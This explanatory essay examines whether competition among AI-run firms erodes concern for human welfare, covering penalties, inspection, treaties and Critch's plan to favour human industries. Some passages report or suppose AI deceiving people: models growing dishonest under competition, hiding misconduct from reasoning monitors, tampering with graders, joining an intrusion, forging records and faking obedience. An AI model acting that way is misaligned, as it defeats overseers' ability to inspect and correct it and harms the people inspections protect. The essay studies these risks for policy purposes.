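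Training can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media influencers. The models became less honest as they became more competitive, even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. In these settings, honesty was a competitive disadvantage, consistent with the fourth premise.

But that premise isn't always true. When a practice improves welfare and also raises profits, competition spreads it. For example, a home-care company that checks on its patients may help them live longer, and so collect fees from them for longer.

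The claim that nothing offsets the cost of valuing welfare is the weakest one today. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that users' demands have shaped AI systems so far, and that developers do not select these systems for their ability to survive on their own. A company loses users if its chatbot ignores what they want. But users reward what they notice and like, which may differ from what is good for them, and AI-run firms that trade only with one another have no human users.

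How long this shift takes depends on how large the cost is and how quickly firms or AI systems can multiply. In the opening example, careful firms still had 29 per cent of the capital after 50 years. If AI systems could copy themselves every day instead of growing by a few per cent a year, a similar shift might take weeks.

### When helping people pays

Competition can also favour AI systems that help people, even when helping puts them at some disadvantage. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how this could happen if people repair the systems that have been useful to them. Copies of one AI model run the same software, often in the same data centres, so one fault can shut down many of them at once. They are more likely to recover if people want to restore them.

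Suppose each family of AI systems suffers one such crash every ten years. In the other nine years, a family that works only for its own growth doubles in size, while one that uses some of its resources to help people grows by 60 per cent. The table shows how much each has grown after ten years.

| After the crash | Selfish family | Helpful family |
|---|---|---|
| People restore half of the helpful copies, and 1% of the selfish copies survive | 5 times | 34 times |
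| People can't tell them apart, and restore half of both | 256 times | 34 times |
| The selfish family restores a fifth of its own copies | 102 times | 34 times |

Competition therefore favours helpful AI systems only if people can identify them and the systems still need people. Lo and Zhao find that both conditions tend to erode. AI systems gain from learning to repair themselves, which makes them need people less. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort but benefits everyone, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Even when competition favours some help for people, that help may not be enough for them to survive.

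People could also protect themselves by threatening to withhold something AI systems need or to cause them losses. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models this as a bargain over resources between humanity and an AI population. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in people's hands, so people could live as well as they did before AI on a tenth of all resources. If the AI doesn't care about people and can produce everything without them, it will accept a deal that gives them more than a tenth of resources only if, without a deal, they could destroy more than a tenth of what it can produce.

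The threat weakens as AI becomes more productive. If people could destroy 50 units of output when the AI could produce 200, they could threaten a quarter of its output. Once the AI could produce 5,000, the same damage would be 1 per cent of its output.

After that, people's living standards would depend on AI systems caring about them. Mohseni shows that this concern lasts only if systems without it are reliably penalized for lacking it, for example because inspectors fine them, developers retire them or customers leave. The model assumes that systems spread faster when they keep more resources for themselves, but the law could change that.

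### Compete now, help later

An owner who values welfare could do everything a ruthless owner does and decide later how to use the money. Paul Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. He supposes that for any plan an AI system with bad aims could use to gain influence, a group of people with the same resources has a similar plan that works about as well. Two investors, for example, might buy the same robot factories and reinvest every dollar for 50 years. Neither would have a competitive advantage over the other during that time, even if one then built hospitals and the other built more factories.

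If such an AI system held 1 per cent of the world's resources and people held 99 per cent, people could form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, and expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence. Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good starting point for working out what could go wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith added several exceptions to Christiano's list in a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. The table combines some of the most important ones.

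| Exception | Why people could not copy the strategy |
|---|---|
| Unreliable AI | People can't get the most capable AI systems to work for their goals |
| Spending now | People use most of their resources to live, while a rival uses everything to gain influence |
| Fragile bodies | A rival can threaten to release a plague that does not affect machines |
| Persuasion | A rival can change what people want instead of outcompeting them |
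| Recklessness | A rival that doesn't mind ruin can threaten everyone unless it gets half of everything |
| Moral limits | People refuse to win by lying, stealing or causing suffering |
| Growth as the final goal | A rival uses up resources that people want to keep for later |

Christiano gives an example of how people could lose influence by spending now. If they put only a tenth of their resources into gaining influence and the AI system puts in everything, the AI's share of influence rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. He thinks this shift may happen only once, and that the majority could recover some of the loss, for instance by taxing savers.

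Waiting is also a poor way to help anyone who is suffering now. An investor might run crowded chicken sheds for 50 years to pay for an animal sanctuary, but the hens in the sheds will be dead long before it opens. AI workers that end after eight hours, if they are sentient, would also be gone before the help arrived. The strategy protects an owner's future influence, but competing in the meantime may cause the harm that the owner wants to prevent.

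Carlsmith considers the hardest exception to be an agent whose final goal is growth. His example is a "locust" that would burn up a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. An economic version might be a company that ruins farmland to grow 1 per cent faster. Even a rival that wanted only to make paperclips might agree to slow down, because it would want to keep the land for factories, but a company that valued only growth would have no reason to make that deal.

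He thinks Alexander's essay fails to separate these two problems. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so both would benefit from a treaty they could trust. A locust likes the race, so to protect welfare from it, other people would have to prevent anyone from creating it or keep it from growing.

### A penalty of more than 20 million dollars

A majority does not have to copy a ruthless minority if it can stop it. The home-care company saves 2 million dollars a year by skipping the night checks. If inspectors catch it one year in ten, the expected cost of breaking the rule is a tenth of the penalty. The company loses by breaking the rule only if

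penalty > gain ÷ chance of detection = 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 million dollars

If a company's AI learns to forge records so well that inspectors catch the company only one year in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 200 million to deter it. A company worth 50 million cannot pay that, so fines alone can deter it only if inspectors catch it more than one year in 25.

Raising penalties can also make matters worse. Lo and Zhao show that if inspectors make mistakes, strong penalties can favour AI systems that only appear to obey, or that evade control. Real obedience is favoured only if penalties are high enough to discourage misconduct but low enough that faking it does not become more attractive than obeying.

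This could happen, for example, if inspectors sometimes punish honest companies. Suppose they wrongly convict an honest company one year in fifty, and a dishonest company can hide its misconduct completely for 4 million dollars a year. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each choice, including the 2 million dollars an honest company spends on checks.

| Penalty | Make the checks | Skip them | Skip them and hide it | Cheapest choice |
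|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.4 million | $2 million | $4 million | Skip them |
| $60 million | $3.2 million | $6 million | $4 million | Make the checks |
| $150 million | $5 million | $15 million | $4 million | Skip them and hide it |

Any penalty between 25 and 100 million dollars makes honesty the cheapest choice. But if AI cuts the cost of hiding skipped checks to less than 2.5 million, no penalty will make honesty cheapest. Better inspection would help more than larger fines. If inspectors caught half of the companies that skipped checks without hiding it, a penalty of 5 million would be enough, and honest companies would have less to fear from mistakes.

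AI systems have already tried to deceive their inspectors. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised models whenever their written reasoning revealed misconduct. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misconduct instead of stopping it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

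Inspectors would therefore need AI of their own and evidence the company doesn't control. An inspector could ask patients' families about the night checks, or install sensors that the company's robots can't reach. If companies' AI improves faster than the inspectors', the chance of detection will still fall.

### When companies move abroad

If moving abroad costs the company 10 million dollars and lets it skip the checks, the move pays for itself in five years. A government that wants to keep the company may drop the rule.

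American states competed for companies in this way in the late nineteenth century. New Jersey began to let companies own shares in other companies, which most states forbade, and large combinations such as Standard Oil registered there. Delaware copied much of New Jersey's law in 1899. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, companies registered in Delaware instead, and few came back after New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions. Companies could choose which state's law governed them and still sell everywhere, so competition between states weakened the limits on corporate power.

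Competition had the opposite effect on car pollution. California introduced the first American limits on exhaust fumes in 1966, and federal law later allowed it to keep stricter standards than other states. Carmakers could not avoid the limits by moving, because the limits applied to cars sold in California, and the market was too large to give up. From 1977, other states could adopt the same standards, and more than a dozen did. German carmakers that had learned to build cleaner cars for the American market then supported stricter rules in Europe, where some of their rivals were less prepared.

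Rules on sales are harder to escape than rules that depend on where a company registers. If the home-care company earns 3 million dollars a year from patients in a country that requires the checks, it will spend 2 million on the checks to keep those patients. If it earns only 1 million, it will leave. A group of AI companies that needed no human customers, like Critch's production web, would have no such sales to lose, so a government could influence it only through things it still needed, such as land and electricity.

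### Six ways to change which firms grow

Governments, buyers and developers have several levers, each with a different weakness.

| Lever | How it helps firms that serve welfare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entry rules | Firms must pass tests before they can trade | AI systems may behave well only during the tests |
| Liability | Firms that do harm have to pay for it, so they shrink | Firms can hide the harm or lack the money to pay |
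| Buyers' standards | Firms that meet the standard win more sales | People's share of purchases may fall |
| Treaties between states | Firms cannot avoid the rule by moving | A state can gain by cheating |
| Values trained into AI | AI managers serve welfare even when nobody is checking | Versions without these values may grow faster |
| Favouring industries that serve people | Firms that need human customers gain money and political influence | Other industries may outgrow them |

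Penalties work better when combined with a required deposit. The law could make the home-care company deposit 30 million dollars before it started trading, so that it could always pay a penalty of that size. Liability would also affect AI-run companies whose managers didn't respond to incentives. *How to Count AIs* argues that when incentives fail, selection still operates, as it does among ordinary firms. Even if its AI managers never learned why, a company that kept paying damages would eventually run out of money.

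Buyers can set standards without waiting for a government. For example, hospitals could refuse to send patients to any home-care company that doesn't publish its sensor records. A company would still have reason to comply after a change of owners, because even a selfish owner would want the hospitals' business.

Treaties are most useful when every country would be better off if all had the rule. Suppose two countries each gain 10 billion dollars a year from an industry if both have the rule, and 6 billion if neither does. If only one has it, that country gains 4 billion and the other gains 12 billion. Each does better without the rule whatever the other does, so they both end up with 6 billion. Now suppose they agree that if only one drops the rule, the other will impose a tariff that costs the first country 3 billion. A country that drops the rule alone then gains 9 billion instead of 10,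 so neither wants to. But if neither has the rule, a country that adopts it alone still falls from 6 billion to 4, so they would have to adopt it together.

Trained values help where inspectors can't see. An AI manager that cared about the patients would keep up the night checks even if it knew how to forge the records. But trained values aren't enough on their own, because somebody can train a copy that cares less. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes the values of today's AI systems as "acquired preferences" that they learned from people, so further training could presumably change them. Developers would need to keep selecting for concern about welfare, and the law would have to control who could run altered copies.

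Temporary restrictions on AI systems may have little lasting effect. In Lo and Zhao's model, restrictions can make helpful systems dominant, but selfish ones spread again after the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding help.

### Critch's plan to favour human industries

Andrew Critch, who described the production web, wants people to give permanent priority to industries that serve humans and not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. These industries would have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive and well. He calls this regulatory capture on behalf of humanity, using a term that normally describes an industry gaining control of its regulators.

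A home-care company shows how the plan might work, since it earns nothing from patients who are dead or have no money. Even an owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to support clean air and a basic income. Critch also wants these industries to gain enough from AI over about five years to keep pace with the rest of the economy. He has put the idea into practice by starting a healthcare company that uses AI to collect patients' medical records, research their questions and prepare them for appointments.

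One reader asked how people could keep such influence over policy without economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they could not, and said that people must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. He sees healthcare as one place where people still have that power, because they are the final customers.

That power could shrink quickly. Suppose industries that serve people make up 30 per cent of the economy and grow by 5 per cent a year, while the rest grows by 20 per cent. After 20 years, industries that serve people would make up only 3 per cent. To keep them influential, the plan would probably need to tax other industries or limit their growth.

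An industry that needs living customers doesn't necessarily need them to be happy. A healthcare company can earn more from a patient who stays ill than from one who recovers, and an entertainment company can profit from addiction. Favouring farming could keep people fed but also put more hens in crowded sheds. The plan addresses the risk that the economy will stop serving people, but it would need other rules to improve their lives and protect animals.

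### The danger of too much control

Carlsmith expects the best futures to require limits on competition, particularly from AI systems that value growth for its own sake, but he finds those limits frightening too. A government strong enough to prevent anyone in the world from creating such a system could also crush political opponents, block useful inventions and protect incompetent monopolies. People tend to compare unrestricted competition with their favourite version of control, which may not be the version they get.

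Alexander hopes for one superintelligent AI that ends competition. The same danger would be greatest with such an AI, because nobody could replace it if it had slightly wrong values or stopped learning.

Carlsmith is also unsure how bad unrestricted competition would be. AI systems that valued only growth would still have to solve hard problems, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, many of them might be conscious. Their lives could include curiosity and cooperation, or they could consist mostly of suffering. He thinks the chance of a very bad result is high enough that people should not leave competition unrestricted.

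Governments could try to ban only the most dangerous competitors, AI systems that pursue growth for its own sake, and leave ordinary firms free to compete on price and quality. Inspectors would have to detect that goal in systems with a strong incentive to hide it. They would also have to keep checking, because competition would continue to reward anyone who built such a system.
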